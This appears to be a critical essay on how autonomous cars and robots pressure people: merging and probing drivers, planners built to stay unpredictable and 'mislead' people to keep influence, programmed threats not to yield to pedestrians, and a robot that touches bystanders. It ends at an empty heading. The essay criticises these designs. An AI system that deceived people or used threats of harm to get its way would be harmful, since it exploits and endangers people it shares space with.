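A car that weighs everyone's time equally won't take 6 seconds of another driver's time to save 5 of its own. It will also make room for a driver who would save more time by merging than the car would lose. Drivers seem more likely to accept the practice on these terms. Everyone has to merge sometimes, so a rule that lets people in when they save more time than others lose would probably leave most drivers better off over a year. Hooker's idea of implied consent, under which people accept the kinds of interference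 they would commit themselves, fits such a rule better than it fits a car that merges but never lets others in.

*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes a model of route choice in which some self-driving cars are willing to take a longer road to relieve a crowded one. In this model, there is no limit to how much even slight altruism can improve total travel time. The result is about choosing roads and does not directly cover cutting in, but it suggests that *w* need not be large to be worth having.

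Weighting doesn't settle the question of consent. When *h* is 2, the equal-weight car still delays the driver by 2 seconds without the driver's agreement. O'Neill's test is whether the driver could have stopped this by refusing, which depends on what the car would do if the driver kept going. If the car would pull back, the driver can refuse but may not know it, and finding out on a motorway is risky. Indicating well before moving over would help, because the driver could then close the gap while it was still safe.

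The totals also don't show which drivers lose the time. If two drivers would each lose 2 seconds by braking, but one would brake and the other would speed up to keep the car out, the car cuts in front of the one who would brake. If thousands of cars do the same, considerate drivers lose time every day while aggressive drivers lose none. The example also doesn't count the fright of a driver who brakes hard because a car has suddenly appeared in front of them.

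### Acting on a driver to learn about them

Cutting in is safe only if the driver is paying attention and willing to brake. Drivers differ in this, and someone looking at a phone may not brake, but the original planner assumed that all drivers shared the same learned weights.

Sadigh's next planner keeps a set of possible driver types, such as attentive and distracted, and a probability for each. The distracted type puts less weight on avoiding collisions. After each driver action, the car raises the probability of the types likely to have taken it. Attentive and distracted drivers behave similarly on an empty stretch of road, so a car that only watches learns slowly. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) therefore have the car *probe* the driver by doing something that affects them and observing how they respond.

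The car does this by maximising its ordinary reward plus a bonus for learning:

$$C + \lambda\,\big[H(b_{\text{now}}) - H(b_{\text{next}})\big]$$

Here $b$ is the probabilities the car assigns to different types of driver, $H$ measures how uncertain the car is, and $\lambda$ sets how much the car will give up to reduce that uncertainty. The best probes are actions that different types would respond to very differently, such as nudging into the driver's lane, braking a little in front of them, or inching into an intersection.

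Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried this in the simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Over the whole study, the car's average estimate of the probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was not. The car that probed the driver was more accurate in both conditions than the one that only watched. When the driver was on the phone, the probing car acted on its estimate by returning to its own lane, or by stopping or backing up at the intersection.

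A probe can protect the driver, since it is surely better to find out whether someone has noticed the car before completing a merge than after. But the car tests people by creating a small hazard, and the test is riskiest for the inattentive drivers it is meant to detect. Sadigh admits that the planner sometimes came dangerously close to the other car and even hit it, which might be tolerable in a simulator but not on a road.

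Probing is also less open than merging. A driver can guess that a car edging over is trying to move into the lane, but cannot guess that a car braking ahead for no apparent reason is checking whether they are awake. People do inch forward at junctions to see what others will do, but their aim is obvious and everyone knows the custom.

The driver is still an obstacle here, because the car would have nothing to find out if the road were empty. If the operator kept drivers' reactions and used them to improve its models for the whole fleet, it would benefit from having people to provoke, and each driver would be a tool as well as an obstacle. Sadigh's participants, by contrast, had agreed to provide data.

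Some probes make room for a driver instead of pushing into the lane. In one simulation, the car slowed down and shifted away to test whether the driver beside it was hoping to merge. The driver finished merging sooner than when the car only watched, even though the car's reward did not include helping the driver. A designer who cares about other drivers could choose probes of this kind whenever they are informative enough.

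Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, also use what a probe reveals to influence the driver. In their simulation, a fast driver follows a self-driving car that alternates between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing. Watching alone gives an estimated desired speed of 19.86 metres per second, roughly the speed at which the driver is stuck behind the car. Probing raises the estimate to 23.56, much closer to the true figure of 25. The car then slows down and blocks the driver until they change to the inner lane. Wang and colleagues present this as helping drivers who are too "egocentric" to think of changing lanes. The driver does end up in a faster lane, but the car achieves this by making the original lane slower, and nobody has yet asked real drivers whether they would welcome it.

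### Drivers who catch on

All of these planners assume that a driver will respond to the same move the same way every time. Sagheb and colleagues tested this assumption with 45 people online and 10 in a simulator, each of whom met a pushy self-driving car 36 times. By the end, the online participants were choosing to pass it more often, and the simulator drivers were getting further along the road. The simulator drivers had practised beforehand until they scored like experts, so the change probably didn't come only from learning to drive the simulated car.

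The roundabout was an exception for the online participants, who rarely yielded there even at the start. The researchers suggest that they may have thought they had the right of way. If so, the car has most of its influence where priority is unclear, and people who are confident they have the right of way are harder to influence.

Sagheb and colleagues attribute the fading to the car's model of people. After a few merges, a driver who used to brake may accelerate to close the gap, while the car still predicts braking. Their model has two hidden parts, the driver's current strategy (such as driving defensively) and the rules by which the driver changes strategy (such as "slow down if the car merges"). The car's actions affect both, so a merge now can make a driver who yields stop yielding later. The car keeps probabilities over both parts, updates them from the driver's behavior, and chooses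 actions for their effect on current and later encounters. If the rules never change, the model reduces to the earlier methods.

In one simulation, the artificial driver turned aggressive if the car had merged in front of it in more than three of the last six encounters, and turned cautious again after a crash. Over 100 encounters, a car that planned with the new model slowed this driver more than a car with the old model did, and had fewer collisions. Such a car sometimes holds back to keep its influence. In the researchers' example, the car stays in its lane because its model predicts that a driver frustrated with it will swerve around it.

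A robot can also keep its influence by being hard to read. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same project, proposes giving a robot extra reward for keeping people unsure of its aims, including whether it is trying to avoid a collision. Engineers usually want a robot's intentions to be clear, but the paper suggests that robots "may *mislead* humans" so that people can't fully anticipate them.

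The team tested this with a drone that flew across the path of eleven people as they walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower. If they didn't stop for it, the drone had to reverse. In 25 crossings, it backed off whenever the person came within a fixed distance. In another 25, it switched at random between backing off early and holding its course until the person was closer. The drone spent much less time reversing when its behavior was unpredictable (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001), which the researchers take as a sign that people gave way more.

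Reversing time is an imperfect measure of how people treated the drone, because it also depends on the drone's rule. A drone that sometimes holds its course for longer might reverse less even if people treated it no differently. The researchers also noticed that people insisted on going first more often as they got used to the predictable drone, but the increase in its reversing time was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

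The driving study is stronger. Twenty people drove alongside three versions of a simulated self-driving car and met each version 60 times, 30 on a highway and 30 at an intersection. One version used the old planner, one added random noise to the old planner's actions, and one used the new model. The car with the new model held drivers back more than the other two in both settings. It also had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, but no fewer than the noisy car on the highway. Participants found it harder to predict and felt they had to change their driving more because of it. The noisy car's influence still faded, so erratic behavior isn't enough to keep influencing drivers, and the car has to keep track of what they are learning.

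### Whether lasting influence is worse than a nudge

A single nudge delays a driver by a few seconds, and the driver may learn from it. That learning matters morally because it is how people become able to refuse. After a dozen encounters in each setting, many drivers in the first study had found out, without having to complain to anybody, that they could ignore the car or get round it. A car that predicts this learning and plans to counter it takes away drivers' power to refuse just as they are acquiring it. By O'Neill's test, that looks worse than the same number of separate nudges from a car that never adapts.

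One could object that plenty of acceptable influence never wears off. A speed bump slows the same driver for years, and nobody thinks it would be fairer if it stopped working. One goal Sagheb and colleagues have in mind is for a car to keep a reckless driver to a safe speed, and it seems good if the car keeps succeeding.

This is a good reply about duration, but people know exactly what a speed bump will do to them, whereas the unpredictable drone has an advantage only because they can't tell how near it will come before it backs off. Influence that depends on keeping people unsure about their own safety fails the test of openness on the matter they most need to know about. It comes close to a threat, even if the robot would always stop in time.

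A car that cuts in less often so that drivers don't get fed up with it is much easier to defend than one that can cut in freely because nobody can work out how to resist it. Both plan around how people adapt, but the first responds to drivers' annoyance by giving them less cause for it. Although it holds back only so that it can keep influencing them later, drivers are still better off with a car that has to limit how often it cuts in.

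The collision figures don't show that lasting influence is safer in general. Drivers who had learned to resist the simpler cars did crash more at the intersection, but every car in that study was rewarded for holding people back, and none had a destination of its own. The comparison shows that a clever pushy car can be safer than a clumsy one, but not that either is safer than a car that leaves people alone.

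### Who should adapt to whom

The usual defence of assertive cars is that human drivers behave this way all the time and traffic would jam if they didn't. Sadigh writes that cars which plan for their influence are "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". The freezing robot problem supports the point about efficiency, since a car that never edges over in dense traffic may never get room to merge. A car stopped at the end of a slip road is also a hazard.

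The defence is right that some assertiveness is acceptable, but it is less convincing as an argument that a car may do whatever people do. A person who cuts in risks their own safety and can wave an apology, and is usually only one driver among many with different habits. A popular self-driving system puts the same habit into every car that runs it, so a rule that is slightly too aggressive affects everyone who drives near those cars. People also speed and tailgate, so the fact that people do something doesn't make it acceptable for a car.

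In *Automated Cars meet Human Drivers*, Nyholm and Smids question the assumption that the machines should be the ones to adapt. They argue that automated cars and people differ in how they act and form expectations of each other, and that these differences are likely to cause crashes when the two share the road. One remedy is to make automated driving more like human driving. They think we should also take seriously ways of making human driving more like automated driving, including technological ones. A device that keeps a car below the speed limit would be an example.

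In their view, a city that finds robotaxis too cautious has at least two options. It can call for the cars to drive more assertively, or it can get people to leave bigger gaps and let others in. The second option would burden people who never chose to share the road with robots, which is a real objection. But people should already be doing some of what it requires, such as obeying the speed limit.

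Like the changes Nyholm and Smids ask for, a car that blocks a speeding driver makes human driving more like automated driving, but it differs from a law requiring speed limiters in who decides. Voters can debate such a law and repeal it. A driver stuck behind the car can't do either, and may not even know that it is blocking them because of their speed. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) notes that critics have found that every strategy proposed so far compromises human values, and it names democracy and accountability along with safety.

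This issue already arises with robotaxis, and their safety record gives the defence some support. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo robotaxis, which had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is good evidence that the cars are safer overall, but it doesn't isolate the effect of assertive driving. The crash rate also leaves out cases where people braked in time to avoid a collision.

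Some recent incidents are poor evidence of pushiness, though they look like it. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video from San Francisco in which a Waymo tries to get around police cars running a traffic break, a rolling block that slows everyone behind it. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that California regulators then banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing this and other incidents. The company paused interstate driving nationwide and issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic.

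A rolling block slows drivers by putting a car in front of them, much like the method that Sadigh's planner discovered. The Waymo failed to respond to one. Neither report shows that Waymo had set its cars to drive more assertively around other drivers, or that this car's movements were meant to make anyone give way. Judging that would require knowing how much the software will delay other people to save its own car time, and whether the car backs off when they refuse to yield. Waymo carried out the recall with a software update. An operator could also use an update to change how assertively its cars drive, and the driver in the next lane would find out only when one of them cut in.

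## A vehicle that might not stop for pedestrians

Blocking a self-driving car is more dangerous for a pedestrian, who risks a broken leg, than for a driver who refuses to let it merge and risks a dented wing. The risk of injury is why pedestrians usually give way to cars even when they have priority. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles and Cities* (2016), Adam Millard-Ball, a planning researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued that self-driving cars could reverse this pattern.

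Millard-Ball compared a crossing to the game of *chicken*, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians nearly always give way today, because they would be hurt more in a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. A self-driving car won't be drunk or distracted, and it follows the law. As long as it has room to brake, anyone who knows this can step into the road and expect it to stop. Millard-Ball imagined "pedestrian supremacy" in the city centres of 2050, where traffic is gridlocked, people cross wherever they like and children play basketball in residential streets.

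The result is the freezing robot problem, except that here the car stops because people have learned that it will. Millard-Ball offered the argument as a thought experiment, and UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* reported that he had not yet tested it by stepping in front of a self-driving car. A little evidence comes from a trial in which pedestrians knowingly blocked automated minibuses about once every three hours. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, mention the trial in their 2018 consultation paper on automated vehicles. Blocking at that rate is a nuisance, but it is far from happening at every encounter.

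### A small chance of not yielding

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, used game theory to work out how a vehicle could avoid being exploited by pedestrians. They concluded that it should usually yield but keep a small chance of driving on. A single-turn version of the game shows how this is meant to work.

Suppose the vehicle and the pedestrian decide at the same moment. Yielding costs *T* seconds, and going first costs nothing. If both go, they clash, and each loses the equivalent of *U* seconds, which is the amount of time they would give up to avoid a clash. If the other side goes with probability *q*, then going costs *qU* on average and yielding costs *T*. Neither choice is better than the other when

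$$qU = T, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{T}{U}$$

When both sides go with this probability, neither can do better by changing. Game theorists call this a *mixed equilibrium*, because each side mixes its two choices at random. The table shows what happens to the vehicle when *T* is 2 seconds.

| | Chance that each side refuses to yield | Chance of a clash | Vehicle's average wait | Vehicle's average clash cost | Vehicle's total loss |
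|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U* = 100 | 2% | 0.04% | 1.96 s | 0.04 s | 2 s |
| *U* = 3 | 67% | 44% | 0.67 s | 1.33 s | 2 s |

A vehicle that always yields also loses 2 seconds. The threat therefore saves no time, because the vehicle loses exactly as much in clashes as it gains by waiting less. The pedestrian, who lost no time when the vehicle always yielded, now loses 2 seconds on average too.

The threat works better if the vehicle can commit to a slightly higher chance of driving on. With *U* at 100 and a 3% chance of driving on, a pedestrian loses 3 seconds on average by stepping out and 2 by waiting. Anyone who knows the odds will wait, and the vehicle can go once it detects them waiting. Charles Fox probably has something closer to this in mind. In the Scottish Law Commission's joint analysis of responses to the consultation, he compares the threat to nuclear deterrence and expects vehicles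 to carry it out extremely rarely.

But if everyone waits, raising the chance of not stopping from 3% to 100% has no downside for the vehicle, which then never has to slow down. As Millard-Ball puts it, a good way to win at chicken "is to behave as a sociopath". In this simple game, a designer has no reason to keep the chance at 3%. The reason not to raise it is that some people would step out anyway, because they don't know the odds, don't see the vehicle or can't stop in time.

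### The game with many turns

The full model, called Sequential Chicken, divides the approach into squares and turns. On each turn, the vehicle and the pedestrian each move either one square (slow) or two (fast). If one slows down and the other doesn't, the faster one gets ahead and passes first. If they make the same choice, they stay level and choose again, closer to the point where their paths cross.

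Fox and colleagues solve the game by working backwards from the crossing point. The positions next to it have known outcomes, such as a clash, which determine the best choices one turn earlier, and so on back to the start. In the solution, each side is very unlikely to slow down while the two are far apart. The chance rises towards one half as they get closer but never reaches certainty, so it is always possible that neither will slow down in time.

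One might hope that the extra turns would let the vehicle do better than it does in the one-turn game. They don't, at least when both sides have the same costs. Let *s* be the cost of slowing down once, *q* the chance that the other side goes fast, and $L_n$ the vehicle's expected loss when both are *n* squares away. Slowing down costs *s*, and if the other side slows down too, the game continues one square closer. Because the vehicle is indifferent between its two choices, its expected loss is the same as if it slowed down:

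$$L_n = s + (1-q)\,L_{n-1}$$

The last term is always positive, so the loss is greater than *s*. The loss comes close to *s* if the vehicle and pedestrian start far apart. A vehicle that always yields to a pedestrian who always goes loses exactly *s*, so the full game is slightly worse for the vehicle than giving way every time.

In exchange, the vehicle waits less, because two evenly matched sides each go first about half the time. But the risk of clashes cancels out the benefit of the time saved. The trade could still seem worthwhile to an operator who tracks journey times carefully and leaves others to deal with the clashes.

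The two sides are rarely evenly matched. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, a review of their work, Camara and Fox (2022) report that the side with more to lose from a clash has to yield more often. They add that this can make it rational for people in a hurry to buy a heavy SUV, until other drivers buy them too.

The model also leaves out swerving, stopping completely and any signal other than speed. Fox told the Law Commissions that a vehicle must be capable of carrying out a credible threat "in order to make any progress at all". The 2018 paper makes a narrower claim, that its result applies when position is the only signal of intent, and it suggests that other signals might reduce the chance of a collision. A light that means "I am waiting for you" would help two polite people who have both slowed down, but it would help less with someone who has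 decided to walk out regardless.

### Discomfort instead of collisions

Camara and Fox call it "undesirable and unethical" to program a vehicle to cause occasional crashes. They propose using a milder penalty more often, such as spraying water at people who deliberately block the vehicle or embarrassing them with a horn. They chose to study another option, driving close enough to make a pushy pedestrian uncomfortable.

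The chance of a penalty needed to deter a pedestrian is *T*/*U*, so a milder penalty has to be more frequent. If a pedestrian loses 2 seconds by waiting, a 2% chance of a penalty equivalent to 100 seconds deters them, but a penalty equivalent to 10 seconds requires a 20% chance. Far more people would experience the milder penalty, including many who had done nothing pushy.

The milder penalty also creates a problem that a collision doesn't. A vehicle has no personal space, so it is not penalized for coming close to someone. Unless something else is added to its objective, its best strategy is always to go and never yield. The designer has to include the pedestrian's discomfort in the vehicle's objective, just as the designer of a merging car has to include the other driver's time.

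In earlier work, Camara and Fox (2021), in *Space Invaders*, estimated how discomfort changes with distance and introduced the idea of a *trust zone*. This is the range of distances at which the vehicle can still stop but the pedestrian can no longer get out of its way. Its two edges are

$$d_{\text{crash}} = v_c t_c + \frac{v_c^2}{2\mu g}, \qquad d_{\text{escape}} = v_c t_p + \frac{w\,v_c}{v_p}$$

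Here $v_c$ is the vehicle's speed, $w$ its width, $v_p$ the pedestrian's walking speed, $t_c$ and $t_p$ the reaction times of the vehicle and the pedestrian, $\mu$ the grip of the tyres and $g$ gravity. If the vehicle is closer than $d_{\text{crash}}$, nobody can prevent a collision. If it is further away than $d_{\text{escape}}$, the pedestrian can still get across without relying on it.

If a vehicle 2 metres wide travels at 5 metres per second, with reaction times of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.7, the trust zone for someone walking at 1.1 metres per second runs from about 7 to 14 metres. For someone walking half as fast, it runs from about 7 to 23 metres, so they have to rely on the vehicle over more than twice the distance.

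When the vehicle moves at walking pace, the edges of the zone are within 4% of the personal distances that the anthropologist Edward Hall measured in the 1960s. Camara and Fox suggest that the zone may explain Hall's distances. If they are right, it is harder to justify treating discomfort as a separate and harmless penalty. People would dislike a vehicle being so close partly because they depend on it to stop. Once they were certain it would stop, they would lose some of that discomfort and might start walking out in front of it again.

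### A trial with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first test of the model with a real self-driving vehicle and human pedestrians. The vehicle was a small one-seater carrying a member of the research team, who held down a switch that cut the power when released. Firmware limited it to 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. To match this, the 27 volunteers had to take small steps, putting one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to between a third and a quarter of their usual pace.

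Each volunteer crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. Volunteers knew that the vehicle would change speed to let them pass or try to go first, and that a person on board would stop it if they were in danger. If the person did so, the crossing counted as failed and the volunteer as "dead". Twice a second, the software checked whether the vehicle and volunteer were on course to reach the crossing point at about the same time. If they were, it used Sequential Chicken to choose between full speed and half speed, with the penalty for a clash set at 100 seconds.

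The researchers recorded 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflicts, where the pedestrian and the vehicle would have reached the crossing point at about the same time. Pedestrians went first in 57% of these conflicts. In 26%, the pedestrian slowed down immediately. Very few pedestrians had yielded at 4 metres from the crossing point, but nearly all had by the time they reached it if the vehicle hadn't yielded first. The model fitted this pattern well overall, but in the last metre it predicted that people would yield about half the time, whereas almost everyone did.

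The 57% is weak evidence of who would win on a street. After each crossing, the researcher moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost. This produced many close contests but also pushed the results towards an even split.

In the best fit, avoiding a clash was worth just 3 seconds to the volunteers, although Soni and Fox would expect people to value avoiding a real collision at something like millions of seconds. They suggest that volunteers may have been avoiding uncomfortable near misses as well as collisions, since the model counts both as clashes. The volunteers also had good reason to think they wouldn't be hurt, because the vehicle was crawling and an operator was ready to stop it. The operator made three emergency stops, and all three volunteers involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator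 and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

Earlier experiments make the second explanation more likely. According to Camara and Fox's review, pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory also behaved as if a clash were only as bad as a delay of about 3 seconds. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could run them over, people behaved as if a collision were as bad as an almost infinite delay. The 2026 volunteers therefore behaved more like people playing a game in a laboratory than like people who thought a car might hit them.

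The trial also had no comparison vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show that the threat made people give way more often or that it would keep a vehicle from freezing. People slow down as they approach most moving machines anyway. The trial does show that the software can run on a real vehicle and that people yielded in roughly the predicted pattern, though the threat was very weak under the trial's conditions.

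### Whether the threat is coercion

Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they don't. Whether a pedestrian is worse off depends on how they could reasonably expect to be treated. At a crossing where they have priority, they can expect to cross safely. If engineers program a vehicle to sometimes drive on so that people will wait, they are coercing people into giving up something they are entitled to. Lowering the chance that the vehicle drives on makes this less dangerous, but it is still coercion, just as it would be if a mugger carried out only one threat in fifty.

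A vehicle that might not stop is easier to defend where it has priority over pedestrians. Someone who steps in front of a train can't complain of being threatened, and FiveAI, a developer of self-driving software, told the Law Commissions that pedestrians who fail to move could reasonably expect some possibility of injury. But a train can't stop in time, whereas the vehicle's engineers would have decided that it sometimes shouldn't stop even when it could, so that other people take the risk of being hit seriously. A pedestrian who crosses where they shouldn't may deserve a blast of the horn, but they don't deserve to be injured.

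Carrying out the threat also changes how the vehicle treats the pedestrian it hits. Until then, it treats them only as an obstacle. Hitting them doesn't get the vehicle to its destination any sooner, and is useful only because it makes the next pedestrian believe the threat. The vehicle is then using the injured person to control how others behave, which on Quinn's view is harder to justify than treating them as an obstacle.

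Engineers could avoid this by announcing that the vehicle might not stop while secretly programming it always to stop. Nobody would be hit on purpose, but the vehicle would rely on deception to control people, and the bluff would last only until somebody examined the software or tested the vehicle on the street.

Edging forward is different if the vehicle is certain to stop before touching anyone. Apollo Vehicle Safety, another respondent to the consultation, distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately allowing contact. The Freight Transport Association would allow edging only among pedestrians who were already moving and so could get past the vehicle. With both limits, a vehicle that has priority would behave much like a porter pushing a trolley through a crowd. People may find it irritating, but they can see why it is moving forward and can refuse to move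 without being hurt.

### The comparison with human drivers

The Law Commissions asked whether it would ever be acceptable to program a vehicle to "edge through" pedestrians so that anyone who didn't move faced some chance of injury. Of the 125 respondents to this question, about 60 were strongly opposed and about 30 argued in favour, most with conditions. One respondent called it a "crazy question". The respondents were people and organisations who chose to take part, so the numbers don't measure public opinion.

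Yet human drivers do edge towards pedestrians until they move. The consultation paper gives the example of a driver with right of way on a busy shopping street, and suggests that this might sometimes be acceptable. If so, forbidding a machine from posing the same risk can seem unfair.

Most of the danger that keeps pedestrians back today comes from drivers' mistakes. People worry that a driver hasn't seen them, but nobody deliberately distracts drivers to make pedestrians more careful. Sequential Chicken would replace that danger with one that engineers choose. Camara and Fox acknowledge that there is almost no precedent for building machines that deliberately harm members of the public, even when this helps a larger number of others.

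A human driver can also see why people are standing in the road. The consultation paper gives the example of a group gathered around an injured person, where edging forward would clearly be wrong. A vehicle that recognised only that pedestrians were blocking its path might treat them as people taking advantage of it.

The best argument from human driving for a tiny programmed threat is that a self-driving vehicle with one could still be much safer overall than human drivers. With *U* at a million seconds and *T* at 2, the vehicle would refuse to yield in two in a million conflicts, and pedestrians who played the game would hardly ever be hit. But the same vehicle would be safer still without the threat, so the time saved has to justify the threat. In the symmetric game above, the threat doesn't reduce the vehicle's total loss.

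### People who can't play

The calculation assumes that the pedestrian sees the vehicle, understands the risk and can slow down. A small child may do none of these. A blind person may not know that the vehicle is there, and someone with a walking frame may already be too far across to turn back. If a fleet had a million conflicts a day with people who couldn't give way, it would hit about two of them every day, even with the chance of not stopping set at two in a million.

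Several respondents to the consultation raised this concern. DeafblindUK said edging would be acceptable only if sensors could stop the vehicle before any contact with people who are deaf, blind or unable to move out of the way. Meeting that condition would remove the threat of collision for everyone, because the vehicle can't always identify these people. Deafness is invisible, and a healthy adult may be looking the other way.

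Engineers might respond by trying to predict how each pedestrian will behave. Camara and Fox suggest that age, gender and clothing might help, but warn that such predictions could amount to prejudice. Fox also told the Law Commissions that early research suggested older people may be more assertive because they expect drivers to give way. A vehicle might then class an older person as an aggressive player when they had stepped out expecting courtesy.

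Penalizing pedestrians with discomfort instead of collisions reduces the physical danger but doesn't make the game fair. Someone who walks slowly spends longer close to the vehicle, and someone who can't step back can't end the discomfort by yielding. The penalty is supposed to give people a reason to change what they do, but it only causes discomfort for those who can't.

### Cars with different priorities

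Yoo and Slavkovik (2026), in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, start from the observation that people tend to want other people's cars to protect pedestrians but prefer their own car to protect its passengers. They therefore propose two types of car: one that puts people outside the car first and yields to pedestrians who step out, and one that puts its passengers first and drives on. Pedestrians know that both types exist but can't tell which one is approaching.

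In their model, pedestrians have a reason to step out only if the share of yielding cars is at least

$$\bar{p} = \frac{e-a}{c-a}$$

where *c* is the pedestrian's payoff when the car yields, *e* the payoff for waiting and *a* the payoff for a collision. With the numbers from the one-turn game, these are 0, −2 and −100, and the threshold is 98%. The remaining 2% is *T*/*U* again. The risk that Fox and colleagues spread across every vehicle is concentrated here in two cars out of every hundred, which never yield.

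When the share of yielding cars is below the threshold, pedestrians wait for every car. Above it, two outcomes are stable. Pedestrians may still wait, or they may step out, in which case only the yielding cars stop. Yoo and Slavkovik suggest that policymakers might keep the share of yielding cars just below 100%, so that the assertive cars deter pedestrians from stepping out. At 99%, however, pedestrians could reasonably decide to step out, and one encounter in a hundred would then end in a collision.

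The proposal allows for differences in people's values, but only the car's owner gets to act on theirs. A pedestrian who thinks cars should always stop still has to wait for all of them. It is also doubtful that the assertive type protects anyone. Yoo and Slavkovik say they model dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable, but in their game the car can always stop. The assertive type prefers a minor collision to a delay, so it mainly protects its passengers' time.

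They also hope that manufacturers will advertise the ethical principles behind their cars. That would be more honest, but it would weaken the deterrent, because pedestrians who could recognise the yielding cars by make would no longer mistake them for the assertive ones.

### Creeping at crossings

People in San Francisco have already described some self-driving cars this way. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analysed 325 public comments sent to a California regulator about paid robotaxi services. One resident wrote that the cars "harass pedestrians in marked crosswalks by creeping up on us". Another, who couldn't make eye contact with a driver, wrote, "I don't want to play chicken with a robot car". Others objected that companies were testing the cars on residents without their consent.

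Some residents reported the opposite, including a frequent pedestrian who found that the cars respected people on foot much better than human drivers did and had "unlimited patience". Nordhoff's keyword count includes only one sentence about safety benefits, but the paper quotes eight supportive comments on that subject, so the count is a poor guide to how many people held each view. The commenters had also chosen to write to a regulator that was deciding whether to let the services expand.

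None of the complaints shows that a company programmed its cars to pressure pedestrians. A car may creep forward to get a view around a parked van, or because its software keeps changing its estimate of where someone is going. But the person on the crossing can't tell this from a deliberate attempt to hurry them, and may step back either way. So even a company that doesn't want to threaten anyone has a reason to stop its cars well short of an occupied crossing and keep them still until the person is clear.

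## A robot that touches people to clear its path

Since 2015, engineers at Waseda University in Tokyo have been developing an indoor robot that touches people on purpose. It is about the size of an adult, moves on wheels and has an arm. If somebody is standing in its way with their back turned and doesn't react to its voice, the robot presses on their shoulder or back to get them to step aside.

The robot presses lightly, and stepping aside takes a few seconds, so far less is at stake than on a road. But it touches a person's body to complete its own errand, and the person may not know the robot is in the corridor until they feel its hand.

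### From furniture to people

Engineers already had a method for robots whose way is blocked by furniture. The robot's planner adds up the length of the route, the number of objects to move and how far each has to go, and the robot can push a chair aside if that gives a lower total than driving round it. The Waseda team wanted a similar method for the freezing robot problem, where people are in the way, and in 2019 they proposed treating people as "movable obstacles with intentions".

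The phrase makes the work sound colder than it is. The same engineers wrote that people are not objects, and they measured how people felt about the robot as well as how well it got through. Still, a planner for furniture only has to account for how hard a chair is to move. The Waseda robot deals with people, who can refuse to move, and it has trouble accounting for that.

In early experiments the team pressed on standing people and found that they moved roughly in the direction of the force, and that the back and shoulder were the best places to press. Shigeki Sugano (菅野), who led the project, reports in *知能ロボットと人間との相互誘導に関する研究* that a force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, moved people by 6.1 centimetres at most, and in some positions hardly at all. That is far too little to let a robot through, so a press that light clears a path only if the person understands it as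 a request to move and steps aside.

### Six ways to get someone to move

The 2019 design gives the robot six *inducements*, the team's word for actions that get a person to notice the robot, make room for it or feel more at ease with it. The team graded them by strength.

| Inducement | What the robot does | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Path indication | Steers towards the gap it is going to use | Low |
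| Arm contraction | Pulls in its arm as it comes near someone | Low |
| Deceleration | Slows down | Low |
| Speech | Says "Excuse me" or "Please let me pass", and "Thank you" afterwards | Medium |
| Passive touch | Cushions the contact with its arm if someone bumps into it | Medium |
| Touch to notify | Presses on a person in the direction that will widen the gap | High |

The robot chooses what to do based on the width of the gap. If the gap is at least 1.3 times the robot's own width, it slows down slightly and drives through. If the gap is narrower but still passable, it goes more slowly, pulls in its arm and speaks. If the gap is under 90 centimetres, it can't fit, so it asks the person to let it pass. If they don't respond, it stops behind them and touches them.

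### One encounter, step by step

A robot that chooses by width alone may use its path to signal to someone who is looking the other way. In 2023 the team published a control loop that first estimates whether the person has noticed the robot and afterwards checks whether they moved.

Suppose a traveller is standing in a corridor, talking to a friend and facing away from the robot.

1. The robot predicts how far its centre will be from the traveller's when it draws level. It wants at least 1.3 metres, which is 1.3 times the combined width of the robot (0.6 metres) and a person (0.4 metres). On its present course the distance would be 0.5 metres, so the two would brush against each other. It needs another 0.8 metres.
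2. It judges from the direction of the traveller's head whether they have noticed it. If the robot is within 15 degrees of where the head is pointing, awareness counts as high. Out to 100 degrees it counts as low, and beyond that as none. This traveller has none.
3. Steering to one side would be wasted on someone who can't see it, so the robot starts with its voice: "Let me pass, please."
4. It measures the gap again. If the traveller has moved far enough, it thanks them and goes through. If they haven't moved and still haven't looked round, it touches their back or upper arm with a force of up to 50 newtons.
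5. If the gap is still too small, the robot gives up and looks for another route.

The robot never touches people who are walking. If someone walks towards it while looking at it, the robot steers to one side and expects them to steer to the other. If they go the wrong way, the robot does all the avoiding itself. When a standing person doesn't cooperate, however, the robot touches them before it gives way.

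The final check also measures only where people are. Someone who calls out "just a minute" without turning round counts as unaware, so the robot puts a hand on their back. When a person stays put, the robot has often failed to convey its intent, as the team says, but some people will have understood and said no. O'Neill's test requires that a refusal would stop what is being done, and here refusing the request leads the robot to touch the person. A robot that listened for an answer before reaching out would avoid much of this problem.

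### What the experiments found

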